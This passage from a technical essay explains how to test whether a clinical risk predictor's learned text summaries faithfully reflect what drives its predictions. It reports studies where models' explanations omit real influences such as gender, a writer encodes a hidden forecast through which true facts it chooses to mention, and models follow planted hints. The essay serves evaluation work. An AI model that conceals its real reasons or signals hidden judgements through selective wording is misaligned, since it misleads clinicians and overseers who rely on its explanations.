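Deleting both sentences about the kidney problem lowers the predicted risk by 0.22, but deleting only one changes it by 0.01 or 0.02. Either sentence is enough for the predictor to account for the problem, so testing them one at a time could lead an assessor to conclude wrongly that the predictor ignores the kidneys.

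An assessor can fix this by grouping the atomic claims that repeat or imply one another, then testing each group together. Some overlaps are easy to miss. "Discharged on furosemide" doesn't mention heart failure, but most people who know the drug would suspect it, and the predictor may have learned the same association. Counterfactual edits need the same grouping. If the assessor reversed the creatinine result but left "acute kidney injury" in place, the text would contradict itself, and the predictor's response would be hard to interpret.

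Deleting statements one at a time can also overstate their combined effect. A predictor might raise the predicted risk by 0.20 only when a patient both takes furosemide and lives alone, perhaps because nobody is there to notice a missed dose. Deleting either statement would lower the predicted risk by 0.20, and so would deleting both. Adding the two separate effects would give 0.40, twice the actual combined effect.

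With four statements, the assessor can simply run all 16 combinations. *Shapley values*, which Parcalabescu and Frank (2023), in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, use to measure how much each word of an input contributes, turn such results into one number per statement. Each statement gets its average effect over the possible orders of adding the statements to the text. For the creatinine sentence in the longer text, counting only the two kidney sentences, this is:

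φ = ½ × [(0.70 − 0.69) + (0.68 − 0.48)] = 0.105

The other kidney sentence gets 0.115, and the two values add up to the joint effect of 0.22. The number of combinations doubles with each added statement, reaching about a million for 20, so Parcalabescu and Frank run only a random sample. The joint effect is probably the better number to show a clinician, who might take a Shapley value of 0.105 to mean that correcting one sentence would lower the risk by about 0.1, when the risk would hardly change.

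The same applies to the original four-sentence text. Before concluding that its predictor does not use the information about kidney function, the assessor should delete the creatinine sentence along with each of the other sentences in turn. If deleting the creatinine sentence still adds about 0.02 to the fall each time, the conclusion is much better supported.

### What happens when researchers edit a model's reasoning

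Few published experiments edit a clinical text intermediate in this way. There is much more evidence about *chain of thought*, the step-by-step reasoning that a language model writes before its answer. Like a clinical text intermediate, it is readable and may or may not affect the prediction that follows.

Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, tested a model with 175 billion parameters on eight sets of multiple-choice questions, collecting 100 samples of reasoning for each question. In one experiment, they cut the reasoning off before the first sentence and after each sentence, and asked the model for an answer each time. In another, a second model introduced a mistake into one sentence, and the original model continued from there. In one question, 30% of a population owned a television and 24% of those people owned at least four. The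 model had originally calculated the correct answer, 7.2%. After the second model changed 24% to 20% in the reasoning, the original model calculated 6%, which was not among the options, and chose 4.67%.

The table shows four of the eight sets. The last two columns give roughly how often the answer changed, averaged over all the places where the reasoning was cut short or contained a mistake.

| Questions | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning | Change after cutting | Change after a mistake |
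|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra (AQuA) | 28% | 43% | 0.44 | 0.52 |
| Logic (LogiQA) | 42% | 43% | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| Mixed subjects (MMLU) | 68% | 71% | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| Easy school science (ARC) | 96% | 96% | 0.02 | 0.07 |

On the algebra problems, the model's answer with full reasoning differed from its answer with no reasoning more than 60% of the time. On three sets of science questions, the two answers differed less than 10% of the time. The model could mostly answer the science questions without reasoning, so it had little need for the text. The logic questions don't fit this pattern, because reasoning barely improved accuracy on them but often changed the answer. This is another reason not to infer from accuracy whether a model used its text. Lanham and colleagues also found that larger models relied less on their reasoning on most tasks.

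### The medical experiments

Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, tested three commercial models (ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini Pro 2.5) on 100 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. Each model answered with up to five reasoning steps, and each step had to include an exact quotation from the question. The researchers then replaced one quotation at a time with the word "REDACTED" and asked the question again. Only about 10% of these replacements changed the model's answer.

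*A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) calls this experiment the closest existing solution for measuring faithfulness in clinical reasoning. The experiment redacted quotations from the question, not reasoning steps as the paper describes. That makes it more relevant to text intermediates, because the model couldn't look up a redacted quotation elsewhere, just as a text-only predictor can't check the record for a statement deleted from its text.

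The models may have used more than 10% of the evidence they cited. An exam question usually includes several findings that point to the same diagnosis, so the model could often reach its answer without any one of them, as with the two kidney sentences. Afolabi and colleagues acknowledge that deleting one step at a time gives only a lower bound, and recommend testing several together. Their outcome measure is also coarse, since a deletion could have cut the model's confidence in an answer from 95% to 60% and still have counted as no change.

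They also report that removing steps improved predictions more often than it harmed them, and read this as a sign that the reasoning was made up afterwards. The comparison is misleading because they calculated harm as a share of deletions in questions the model had got right, and improvement as a share of deletions in questions it had got wrong. ChatGPT-5 had got only 8 wrong. The figures reported for that model imply that deletions spoiled roughly 5% of right answers and corrected roughly 33% of wrong ones. Over 100 questions, that is between four and five right answers lost and between two and three gained, which fits the small fall in accuracy they report.

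Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, edited the reasoning that 14 models wrote on four sets of medical questions, using 200 questions from each set for most models. They cut the reasoning in half, deleted a step, replaced a decisive word, inserted a neutral sentence or swapped neighbouring steps, then had the model continue from the edited version. The median change in accuracy was about zero, and for 11 of the 14 models it was no more than 1.6 percentage points in either direction. For the nine general and medical models that could be compared with and without reasoning, median accuracy was 0.4 percentage points lower when they wrote out their reasoning than when they answered directly.

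Accuracy can stay the same even when individual answers change, but Xu and colleagues also counted how often the original answer stayed the same when they cut the reasoning short. In nine models with usable results, at least one shortened version kept the original answer on 64% to 93% of questions. The count is lenient because a version with three quarters of the reasoning could qualify. Together, the results still suggest that these models usually didn't need what they had written. Most of the models were fairly small, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, and the commercial ones were GPT-4o, its smaller version and Claude Haiku 4.5.

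Their most prominent figure comes from a different kind of test, in which the researchers changed a clinical detail in the question, such as "acute" to "chronic". In 72.9% of cases, the model neither mentioned the new detail nor changed its answer. Changing the question in this way is more like editing the patient's record than editing the text.

Xu and colleagues call the reasoning "decorative", meaning that it doesn't drive the answer. They point out that this is a weaker claim than calling it unfaithful, because reasoning that had no effect could still correctly describe how the model reached its answer. The distinction matters little when a hospital shows a text intermediate as the reason for a predicted risk. If the predictor ignored the creatinine sentence and had no other information about the kidneys, the kidneys can't have been part of the reason.

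### Measuring the edit on other scales

Work outside medicine offers some refinements. *LIFT* (2025) replaces a step of reasoning with a counterfactual statement and measures the fall in the logarithm of the answer's probability:

log p(a | q, r) − log p(a | q, r′)

Here q is the question, a the answer, r the original reasoning and r′ the edited version. On this scale, the fall from 0.62 to 0.41 after deleting "lives alone" is about 0.41. A fall from 0.02 to 0.01 is about 0.69, although the risk changes by only one percentage point. The logarithm is useful for rare outcomes, where halving the risk may matter a lot. For a hospital that acts at a threshold of 0.5, the plain difference in risk is easier to use.

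LIFT then trains the model to score higher on this measure. A developer could train a clinical predictor similarly, but the assessor should then test it with different kinds of edits from those used in training. Otherwise a good result might mean only that the predictor had learned to react to the kinds of edits it was trained on.

*When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* includes a stricter test than checking whether the answer changes. The researchers minimally edit an explanation to support a different answer, then give it to the model in a new session with the original question. The explanation passes only if the model switches to that answer. This has the same advantage as writing down the direction beforehand, because a model that is merely thrown off by the edit will often switch to some other answer. The test works less well when there are only two possible answers.

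Different tests can also give conflicting results for the same text. One popular test adds a hint to the question, such as a suggested answer, and counts the reasoning as unfaithful if the model follows the hint without mentioning it. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) takes reasoning that failed this test, replaces all of it with three dots and checks whether the answer changes. If it does, the model was using the reasoning even though the reasoning left out the hint. Similarly, a predictor may use every statement in a text intermediate while the text omits what led the writer to choose those statements.

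### How much of this applies to a text-only predictor

In nearly all these experiments, the model could still read the question. Parcalabescu and Frank object to the tests of Lanham and colleagues on this ground, because a model that ignores a mistake in its reasoning may be relying on the question. When Xu and colleagues deleted a step, a model could work it out again from the question and continue.

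A text-only predictor can't do that, because it never sees the record. The near-zero changes in the medical experiments therefore give no reason to expect it to ignore its text as a whole. The algebra results of Lanham and colleagues are probably a better guide, since the model there had trouble answering without its reasoning.

The comparison with reasoning models is closer for systems whose predictor also receives inputs other than the text. RASPER's predictor can also use the diagnosis codes, much as a reasoning model can use the question, so a small change in the prediction after deleting "heart failure" from the text wouldn't show that the predictor ignores the condition.

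The uneven use of individual statements does carry over to text-only systems. The redaction experiment is the most relevant because it removed information from everything the model could read, and the answer still usually stayed the same. A clinical assessor has an advantage over those experimenters because a predicted risk is a continuous number, so even a change of 0.02 is visible.

### Edited texts may be unlike the training data

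A common objection to all these tests is that they measure how the predictor reacts to unfamiliar inputs. If every training text mentioned the patient's home, a text that omits it is unfamiliar, and the fall to 0.41 might come more from that than from the loss of the fact. When Lanham and colleagues replaced the reasoning with long rows of dots, accuracy dropped slightly on some tasks, perhaps because the model had not seen such text in training.

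Afolabi and colleagues consider the same problem with the word "REDACTED". They cite Madsen and colleagues (2024), who found that redaction didn't meaningfully alter classification performance. Afolabi and colleagues still treat their own results as likely evidence of unfaithfulness rather than proof, and recommend repeating the test with a neutral placeholder.

Sufficiency is the measure most open to this objection, because it gives one sentence to a predictor that normally receives four. In ERASER's set of yes-or-no questions, the model was on average 0.154 more confident with only the words LIME selected than with the full passage. The rest of the passage may have been distracting, or the model may have behaved erratically when given fragments, and we can't tell which from the figure alone.

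An assessor of a text intermediate can use more realistic edits than a row of dots. A counterfactual edit such as "lives with his daughter" is something the writer might well have written for another patient. The writer also assigns a probability to any text, so the assessor can check whether the edited version is much less likely than the writer's usual output. Neutral edits provide another control. If adding "ate breakfast on the ward" moves the risk by 0.02, then the deletion effect of 0.02 for creatinine is no larger than the effect of an irrelevant change. The 0.21 for "lives alone" would still be much larger.

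Developers could also include shortened texts in the predictor's training data, as Jacovi and Goldberg did for their reversed system, so that a text with a missing sentence is not an unusual input. They must do this before the assessment, because it changes the predictor.

A model may also follow an edited piece of reasoning because it tends to go along with whatever the prompt asserts, even if its own reasoning would not normally have influenced the answer. *Position, Not Provenance* (2026), a study of medical models that read both images and text, argues that earlier tests didn't control for this deference. This tendency can be strong. When Afolabi and colleagues added a hint naming a wrong option, the models chose that option 74% to 85% of the time, although they had answered at least 86% of the questions correctly without hints.

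A text-only predictor is supposed to follow the text, so this worry mostly disappears. But if the writer adds "high risk of readmission" at the end, the predictor may follow that sentence and disregard the clinical facts before it. Deleting the sentence would expose this, so the assessor should test explicit verdicts as well as clinical findings.

### Self-consistency and faithfulness

Parcalabescu and Frank's more basic criticism is that tests of this kind measure *self-consistency*, meaning whether a model's outputs agree with each other, and not faithfulness to what happens inside it. A model could produce its answer and its explanation by different internal processes and still appear consistent whenever someone edited the input. They regard consistency as necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient. When they ran several existing tests on the same 11 models and five tasks, the results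 differed from test to test, which is hard to explain if the tests all measure the same property.

The criticism is strongest for explanations that a model writes about its own answer, because the explanation and the answer are both outputs. In a text-only system, the text is the predictor's input. If changing "lives alone" to "lives with his daughter" lowers the predicted risk from 0.62 to 0.43, that is direct evidence that the statement affected this predictor's output. Someone who certifies that a stated fact drove the risk is claiming this kind of effect.

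Even so, the edits don't show how the predictor got from the statement to the number. Two predictors could respond identically to every edit the assessor tried, one because it had learned something general about support at home and the other because it had memorised a few phrases. They might then give different predictions for the next patient. More varied edits make this less likely, and examining the predictor's internal representations might show how it uses the statement, but *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* found no clinical study that had intervened on a model's internal representations. For now, an assessor can say which statements changed the predicted risk, in which direction and by how much, for the patients and edits tested.

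## Testing whether the text carries a hidden judgement

A predicted risk can depend heavily on a true statement even if the stated fact gives no information about that risk. The writer processes the whole record before it produces any text, so the text can reflect the writer's own forecast for the patient. The forecast may be explicit, in a phrase such as "elevated risk", or implicit, if the writer mentions certain facts only when it predicts that the patient will return to hospital. The implicit kind is called *encoding*, where the choice or wording of the facts carries information about the outcome that the facts themselves don't contain.

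### A true sentence that stands for a guess

Suppose 500 of a hospital's 1,000 patients returned within 30 days. All 1,000 had normal sodium, so sodium can't help predict who returned. The writer's unstated guess is right for 80% of the patients who returned and for 80% of those who didn't. The writer includes "Sodium normal" exactly when it guesses that the patient will return, and nothing else in the texts helps with the prediction.

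| | Returned | Did not return | Share who returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text mentions sodium | 400 | 100 | 0.80 |
| Text doesn't mention sodium | 100 | 400 | 0.20 |

A predictor trained on these texts learns to give a risk of 0.80 when the text contains the sentence and 0.20 when it doesn't. With a threshold of 0.5, it classifies 800 of the 1,000 patients correctly.

This system would do well on the earlier tests. Nothing bypasses the text, and the record supports the sentence for every patient. Deleting the sentence lowers the predicted risk by 0.60, nearly three times the effect that "lives alone" had for the invented patient. An assessor who stopped there might certify that normal sodium raised the predicted risk. A clinician would probably find that odd, but if the writer had used a creatinine result in the same way, she would have had no reason to doubt the explanation.

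Adding "Sodium normal" to every text exposes the problem. The sentence is true for all 1,000 patients, so the edit introduces no errors, but it removes the writer's choice of which texts include it. The predictor now gives everyone a risk of 0.80 and is right only about the 500 who returned. Accuracy falls from 80% to 50%, the level expected by chance.

Real facts usually vary between patients, so their values also carry some information. The assessor can add the fact to every text, using each patient's actual value. Accuracy may fall partly because the predictor wasn't trained on texts that all include the fact, so it helps to train a second predictor on these texts. In the sodium example, the second predictor would also score 50%, because the values don't distinguish between patients. If a second predictor recovered all the lost accuracy, the values would be informative enough to replace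 the writer's choice of whether to mention the fact, though the installed predictor might still be relying on that choice.

### Training can produce the code by itself

Such a code can arise in training without anyone designing it. In *Have We Learned to Explain?*, Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) studied systems in which a selector keeps a few parts of the input and a predictor receives only those parts, with both trained together for accuracy. They ran one such method, L2X, on small images of handwritten digits and let it keep one pixel out of 784. One pixel can't identify a digit, yet the system was 96.0% accurate, compared with 97.8% for a model given the whole image. The selector had classified the digit and encoded the result in the position of the pixel.

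They also proved that the training objective favours this. If the input fully determines the right answer, there are at least as many features as possible answers, and each kept feature adds to a penalty, then the best-scoring system keeps at most one feature. When the outcome is uncertain, different combinations of features can stand for different probabilities. A clinical writer choosing which of ten optional facts to include has 1,024 possible combinations, more than enough to convey a risk to the nearest percentage point.

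Jethani and colleagues' test, EVAL-X, trains a separate evaluator on random selections that keep each feature with probability one half. The selections don't depend on the image, so the evaluator can learn about the digit only from the values of the features. On the pixels L2X chose, the evaluator's accuracy was 11.4%, about the same as guessing. Accuracy for another method, INVASE, fell from 93.1% to 50.3%. Jethani and colleagues' own method, REAL-X, also trains its predictor on random selections, and its accuracy fell only from 93.8% to 86.7%.

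The same thing happened when the task was to recognise an enlarged heart in chest x-rays, about half of which showed one. Using L2X's selections, its own predictor was right on 75.0% of the test images and EVAL-X was right on 54.0%. Two radiologists ranked the four methods' selections on 50 x-rays by how well they supported the diagnosis. REAL-X came first almost every time, with an average rank of 1.08, and the next best method averaged 2.29.

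Jethani and colleagues blame joint training, which lets the predictor adapt to the selector. Both clinical systems described earlier allow this. RASPER's predictor keeps training alongside its writer, and ReToP's predictor trains again on the finished writer's rewrites. That final step makes sense for accuracy, but it is also when a predictor would learn what the writer's omissions mean. An EVAL-X for such a system would be a predictor trained on texts containing randomly chosen facts. If its AUROC on the writer's own texts was much lower than the installed predictor's, that would suggest the installed predictor was using the writer's choice of facts as a signal.

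### A definition of encoding

Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, turned the idea into a precise condition. Let v be the set of facts that the writer chose to state, and let a be their values. Let E be 1 if the writer chose exactly that set and 0 otherwise. The texts encode if, for some texts that actually occur,

p(y | values a, E = 1) ≠ p(y | values a)

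The left side is the chance of the outcome among patients with these values whom the writer described this way. The right side is the chance among all patients with these values, however the writer described them. In the sodium example, the left side is 0.80 and the right side is 0.50.

In their medical example, an explanation method for diagnosing pneumonia displays the patient's height when pneumonia is likely and the patient's hair colour when it isn't. A predictor that sees only the displayed fact can diagnose as accurately as one that has all the data, although neither height nor hair colour has anything to do with pneumonia.

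When the two sides of the formula are equal, the stated values contain all the information about the outcome that the text carries. Puli and colleagues describe this as "what you see is what you get". One simple way to guarantee it is to state the same kinds of facts for every patient, so that the choice of which facts to include can't convey anything.

The mutual information between the writer's choice and the outcome, among patients with the same stated values, measures the amount of encoding. It is zero exactly when there is no encoding. With 500 patients in each group, the outcome starts with 1 bit of uncertainty, and knowing whether the text mentions sodium reduces that to 0.72 bits, so the choice carries 0.28 bits of information about the outcome.

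Their overall score, STRIPE-X, subtracts a multiple of this amount from the EVAL-X score:

STRIPE-X = EVAL-X − α × (information in the choice)

EVAL-X here is the average log probability given to the true outcome, using only the stated values. The sodium values support no better prediction than 0.5 for everyone, so EVAL-X is log 0.5, or −0.69. The choice carries 0.19 nats of information. With α = 20, the setting Puli and colleagues used, the score is −0.69 − 20 × 0.19, or about −4.5. Always predicting 0.5 without using the texts would score −0.69, and Puli and colleagues treat any lower score as a sign of encoding.

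### Leaving out the fact that decides

Puli and colleagues added the penalty because EVAL-X can miss a subtler form of encoding, in which the stated facts matter but the text omits why. Jethani and colleagues give a clinical example involving troponin, a blood marker of heart injury. In a patient with chest pain and abnormal troponin, heart imaging is informative about the risk of death. If troponin is normal, the pain may have another cause, and a chest x-ray may be more informative. A writer with little space could check the troponin and then report only the relevant scan. The clinician would see a real finding that affected the prediction, but not the troponin result that made it relevant.

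In simulated data with this structure, EVAL-X scored an explanation that left out the deciding fact higher (−0.4) than a non-encoding explanation that always showed the same single fact (−0.6). STRIPE-X ranked every encoding explanation below the non-encoding one.

The pressure to hide a judgement comes from the need to be brief. When Puli and colleagues limited REAL-X to one selected item, its selections hid the deciding fact for at least 80% of the simulated inputs and for every image in a test with cats and dogs. So training the predictor on random selections doesn't solve the problem, although it worked well on the digits. Clinical writers face similar limits, since a summary has to be short to be useful.

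Asking a language model to be complete may not work either. Puli and colleagues gave Llama 3 invented film reviews such as "My day was resplendent and the movie was hollow", followed either by "That is it" or by an instruction to reverse the adjectives. They told it to predict the sentiment and select every word it had relied on. For over 70% of the reviews, it selected the adjective that applied to the film but not the sentence that determined which adjective applied. The STRIPE-X score was −2.78. The percentage is weak evidence about current clinical writers, because the sentences were artificial and the model dates from 2024. But the result does show that a model told to list everything can still leave something out, so its output still needs to be tested.

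### Applying the definition to clinical prose

The definition covers selections from a fixed list of inputs, and Puli and colleagues leave extending it to free text for later work. An assessor can partly extend it by splitting each text into atomic claims, as in the grounding check, and recording which facts the text mentions. The formula then becomes a comparison between patients who share a fact.

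Suppose 400 patients live alone. The text mentions this for 150 of them, and 60 of those (40%) returned. It omits the fact for the other 250, and 50 of those (20%) returned. This difference doesn't prove that the text encodes a hidden judgement, because the 150 may also have worse heart failure, which the text states openly. The assessor needs to compare patients who also match on the other stated facts, or fit a simple statistical model to the values of the facts and see whether adding "mentioned or not" improves its predictions for new patients.

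To find out whether the predictor uses that information, the assessor can add "Lives alone" to the 250 texts that omit it. If the average predicted risk rises to 0.40 but only 20% of these patients returned, the predictor has been treating the mention as a warning from the writer. A higher predicted risk alone wouldn't show this, because living alone may itself raise the risk. The mismatch is larger in the sodium example, where the predictor assigns a risk of 0.80 after the sentence is added, but only 20% of the patients returned.

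Two texts can state the same facts in a different order or tone, so wording needs a separate test. A program without access to the record or the outcome could put the facts from every text into one template, in one order. If a predictor retrained on the templated texts did clearly worse, the original wording was probably helping it predict the outcome, provided that the program hadn't lost any facts.

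### When the answer is in the explanation

Work on explanations that accompany a model's answer ran into a related problem. Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, judged an explanation by how much it helped an observer, usually another language model, to predict what the first model had answered. An explanation that merely restated the answer would get full marks. They therefore checked whether the observer could recover the answer from the explanation alone, called such explanations leaking, and gave the two groups equal weight:

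LAS = ½ × (gain from leaking explanations + gain from non-leaking explanations)

Suppose 900 of 1,000 explanations leak and raise the observer's accuracy by 28 percentage points, while the other 100 raise it by 3. The ordinary average gain is 25.5 points, but the LAS is 15.5.

Hase and colleagues don't regard a leak as a fault. They estimate that human-written explanations leak about 85% of the time on a set of commonsense questions and 97% on a set of sentence pairs. With a text-only predictor, every useful text leaks in this sense, because the predictor has to recover the risk from the text alone. So the score can't distinguish a text whose facts point to a high risk from one that contains a code.

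An observer is still useful. A clinician could read the text and estimate the risk the system predicted. She would never estimate 0.80 from "Sodium normal", for example. A wide gap between her estimates and the system's outputs suggests that the text carries information she can't see. It could also mean that the predictor has learned a real pattern unknown to doctors, or that training has changed how it uses some words.

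### Leakage in concept models

Information leakage in concept bottleneck models is the same weakness in numerical form. A network that reads knee x-rays outputs a number such as 0.91 for "bone spur" rather than a yes or no, and *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) points out that such numbers encode more than the probability that the concept is present. The network could learn to output 0.91 for spurs in badly damaged knees and 0.93 for the same spurs in healthier ones, while a radiologist would read both numbers as "almost certainly a spur".

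Parisini, Chakraborti and Harbron (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, propose separate scores for unintended information about the final task and for information that passes between concepts. Information would pass between concepts in a clinical text if the writer mentioned furosemide only for patients with failing kidneys, because the drug's name would then also indicate kidney failure.

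Some designs, including one described in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025), round each concept to yes or no before predicting, which removes the difference between 0.91 and 0.93. Rounding wouldn't help with the sodium sentence, which is already a yes-or-no fact. The remedy in that case is to make the writer fill in every field.

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) disputes that leakage is a defect. It argues that when the list of concepts is incomplete, as it usually is, the claim that leakage makes a model less interpretable is unfalsifiable. The paper examines a model with 22 values tied to concepts and 500 that are not, and finds that the traditional metrics do not rate leaky models as less interpretable. It adds that partial explanations are still useful, and that experts sometimes explain their own reasoning only partially.

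That is a fair objection to sweeping claims about interpretability. But a hospital makes a much narrower claim when it tells a clinician that a specific finding raised a patient's risk, and the sodium example shows that such a claim can be tested and found misleading. Partial explanations are also less risky when the reader knows they are partial, but a clinician could not tell from the four sentences about the invented patient that the writer had more information.

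### Verdicts in plain sight

A phrase like "elevated risk" states a judgement openly but gives no reason for it. A clinician who sees it beside a predicted risk of 0.74 might take the two as independent assessments that agree, when the predictor may have done little more than turn the phrase into a number.

Demirel, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs can construct powerful representations and streamline sample-efficient supervised learning*, measured how much this kind of language helps prediction. They used EHRSHOT, which contains records from 6,739 Stanford Medicine patients and 15 prediction tasks, including readmission within 30 days, new diagnoses and abnormal laboratory results. GPT5-Mini, a commercial language model, wrote the texts. A second model, which stayed fixed throughout the study, turned each text into a list of numbers, and a simple classifier learned to predict the outcome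 from those numbers. GPT5-Mini wasn't trained on the outcomes, so its texts are not learned in the sense used here.

A *local rubric* is a summary written separately for each patient. Its sections cover a snapshot of the patient, the main risk factors, protective factors, unknowns that could change the risk, and a weighing of the evidence. A *global rubric* is a template for a whole task. GPT5-Mini designed it after reading the records of 20 patients who had the outcome and 20 who didn't. It then filled in the same fields for every patient, writing "No data" where the record had nothing.

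To remove the verdicts, GPT5-Mini edited each local rubric. It deleted predictions, phrases such as "increases risk" and the whole section that weighed the evidence, while keeping the facts. A further version asked for a plain list of relevant facts from the start. These are the average AUROCs, including the stripped version's figures from the paper's appendix:

| Text given to the classifier | 10 training patients per class | All training data |
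|---|---|---|
| Record printed as text | 0.609 | 0.699 |
| Local rubric | 0.701 | 0.772 |
| Local rubric, stripped of interpretation | 0.687 | 0.770 |
| Plain list of facts | 0.662 | 0.737 |
| Global rubric | 0.649 | 0.763 |
| Global rubric, filled in by a script | 0.652 | 0.756 |

With 20 training patients, removing the interpretation lowered performance by 0.014. Demirel and colleagues suggest that the interpretive language supplies medical knowledge that the classifier has too few examples to learn. That is plausible, but the 95% intervals for the two versions overlap. The intervals also reflect only the choice of test patients, not which 20 patients the classifier trained on.

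The effect also varied widely between tasks. Stripping reduced the AUROC from 0.663 to 0.549, not far above chance, for predicting low blood sodium, and from 0.739 to 0.717 for readmission. For low blood sugar, it raised the AUROC from 0.670 to 0.709. On the low-sodium task, GPT5-Mini reached 0.706 when asked directly for a forecast, with no training patients. Its verdict therefore predicted low sodium better than the classifier did using the whole summary (0.663), which is consistent with the large fall when the verdict was removed.

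With all the data, the full and stripped versions scored almost the same, at 0.772 and 0.770. Demirel and colleagues trained a new classifier for each version, so, as with the RASPER ablations, these scores can't show whether the classifier trained on full summaries relied on the verdicts. It might still have depended on "elevated risk" for many patients. To find out, someone would have to keep that classifier, reverse the verdict in each summary while keeping the facts the same, and measure how much the predictions changed.

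The stripped summaries also contained judgement. The editing instructions kept the section headings and the order of the items, so each fact stayed under "Main risk factors" or "Protective factors". A classifier could predict quite well by comparing the lengths of the two lists. GPT5-Mini had also chosen the facts while assessing the patient's risk. The 0.770 result therefore comes from texts that could still contain implicit judgements after the explicit ones were removed.

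The plain list of facts did worse, at 0.737. The headings and the selection could explain some of that gap, but the plain lists may also omit the notes about missing information, which Demirel and colleagues think were useful. Removing the headings from the stripped summaries and shuffling the items would help separate these explanations.

The global rubrics are more useful to a hospital that wants to prevent encoding. Every patient gets the same fields in the same order, so the choice of facts can't convey a judgement about any one patient. With all the training data, AUROC was only 0.009 lower than with local rubrics. It was 0.016 lower when a fixed script, whose rules anyone can read, filled in the fields without a language model. With 20 training patients, AUROC was about 0.05 lower for both.

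"No data" can still be predictive, because doctors order some tests only when they are worried. This differs from the sodium sentence because the absence of a test is a fact about the record that the clinician can see. When GPT5-Mini fills in the fields, its wording could also vary with its forecast. Using the script to fill them in largely removes that possibility.

### Changing the record

To find out what led the writer to its forecast, the assessor has to edit the record, run the writer again and give the new text to the predictor. If x′ is the edited record, the effect is:

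f(g(x′)) − f(g(x))

This tests both the writer g and the predictor f, whereas an edit to the text tests only f. It is especially useful for attributes that a hospital wouldn't want to influence the predicted risk, or whose influence it would at least want to know about.

Suppose the invented patient has public insurance. The assessor changes it to private insurance wherever it appears in the record, and has the writer produce 20 texts from each version. None of the 40 texts mentions insurance. The patient lives alone in both versions, but "Lives alone" appears in 18 of the texts from the original record and in only 5 from the edited one. The other sentences don't change. The risk is 0.62 with that sentence and 0.41 without it, so the average risk is 0.60 for the original record and 0.46 for the edited one. Changing the insurance has therefore changed the average risk by 0.14, but a clinician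 reading the text would see only the remark about living alone and not the influence of insurance.

There are four possible results for each attribute:

| | Text names the attribute | Text doesn't name it |
|---|---|---|
| Risk changes | The reader can see the influence | Unacknowledged influence |
| Risk stays the same | The mention had no effect | No sign of influence |

The approach comes from research on explanations that language models give for their own answers. In *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations*, Atanasova and colleagues (2023) inserted words that changed a model's prediction and checked whether the new explanation mentioned them. According to *Walk the Talk?* (Matton, Ness and colleagues, 2025), Turpin and colleagues (2023) found that explanations can hide a model's reliance on spurious patterns and its tendency to agree with the user's suggestions.

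Matton and colleagues give an example based on that work. They asked GPT-3.5 which of two candidates was better qualified to be a nurse, a 54-year-old man or a 26-year-old woman. Over 100 trials it chose the woman 74% of the time. They then swapped the genders and changed nothing else, and it chose the 54-year-old, now a woman, 70% of the time. Its explanations mentioned skills, traits and age, but never gender. If those had been the real reasons, the model would still have preferred the 26-year-old.

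Their method compares two quantities for each concept in a question. The *causal effect* is how far the distribution of the model's answers moves when the concept changes, measured by KL divergence and averaged over the alternative values. The *explanation-implied effect* is how often the model's explanations suggest that the concept mattered. Counting only the one swap, gender has a causal effect of about 0.42 in the nurse example and an implied effect of zero. The faithfulness score is the correlation between the two quantities across concepts:

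F(x) = correlation(causal effects, explanation-implied effects)

A question may contain only a few concepts, which makes a correlation unreliable, so the method uses a statistical model that pools information across questions. A second language model finds the concepts and writes the edited questions.

When the intermediate is text, the rate at which it mentions a fact could replace the implied effect. A good score could still hide a serious problem. Suppose heart function, kidney function, living situation and insurance have causal effects of 0.50, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.15, and the text mentions them 95%, 80%, 60% and 0% of the time. The correlation is 0.82, even though insurance influences the risk and the text never mentions it. Matton and colleagues themselves argue that knowing which influences the explanations hide is at least as important as the score, so the hospital should see the result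 for each attribute.

The tests covered GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, all of which newer models have since replaced. On questions designed to reveal social bias, the models' explanations sometimes hid the influence of that bias and of the models' safety measures. On medical questions, the explanations were misleading about which evidence had influenced the answers.

In a later medical study by Xu and colleagues, the models usually ignored a changed clinical detail in both their reasoning and their answers, which the table above counts as "no sign of influence". This may be a medical error if the detail should have mattered, but the reasoning didn't leave out something that influenced the answer.

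Records also contain other people's forecasts, such as a nurse's note that the patient "will be back within a week". Afolabi and colleagues found that commercial models usually followed a hint toward a wrong answer, so a writer may well adopt the nurse's view and then choose facts to match. The assessor can delete such notes and run the writer again. If the creatinine sentence then disappears, the writer had included it because of the nurse's opinion.

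Edits to the record are harder to carry out than edits to the text. Insurance may appear in a coded field, a social worker's note and a discharge letter. If the assessor changes only some of these, the record contradicts itself, and the contradiction alone could change the text. Some edits also produce unrealistic records, such as a newborn with a pension. Because the writer samples its wording, the assessor should generate two sets of texts from the unedited record and measure how much their average predicted risks differ by chance. If the predictor also receives insurance directly, running it with the same insurance value on the old text and then the new one separates the effect of the text from the direct effect of insurance.

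An influence that the text doesn't name could still be medically reasonable. For example, people with poor insurance may return to hospital more often because they miss follow-up appointments. But if the text attributed the risk to living alone, it would misreport the reason, and a clinician who arranged company at home would be addressing the wrong problem.

A result of no change also does not establish that the patient's finances play no part in the risk. The writer could infer much the same thing about them from the patient's postcode, an unfilled prescription or the referring clinic, so the assessor should change these details together before drawing that conclusion.

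## Testing whether the words keep their ordinary meaning

The earlier tests changed a fact by changing the words that state it, so when the predicted risk changed, the predictor could have been responding to either the fact or those particular words. Training may have given the words a meaning that no clinician would guess. This is called language drift, and it can happen even when every statement in the text is true.

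### How a phrase acquires a new use

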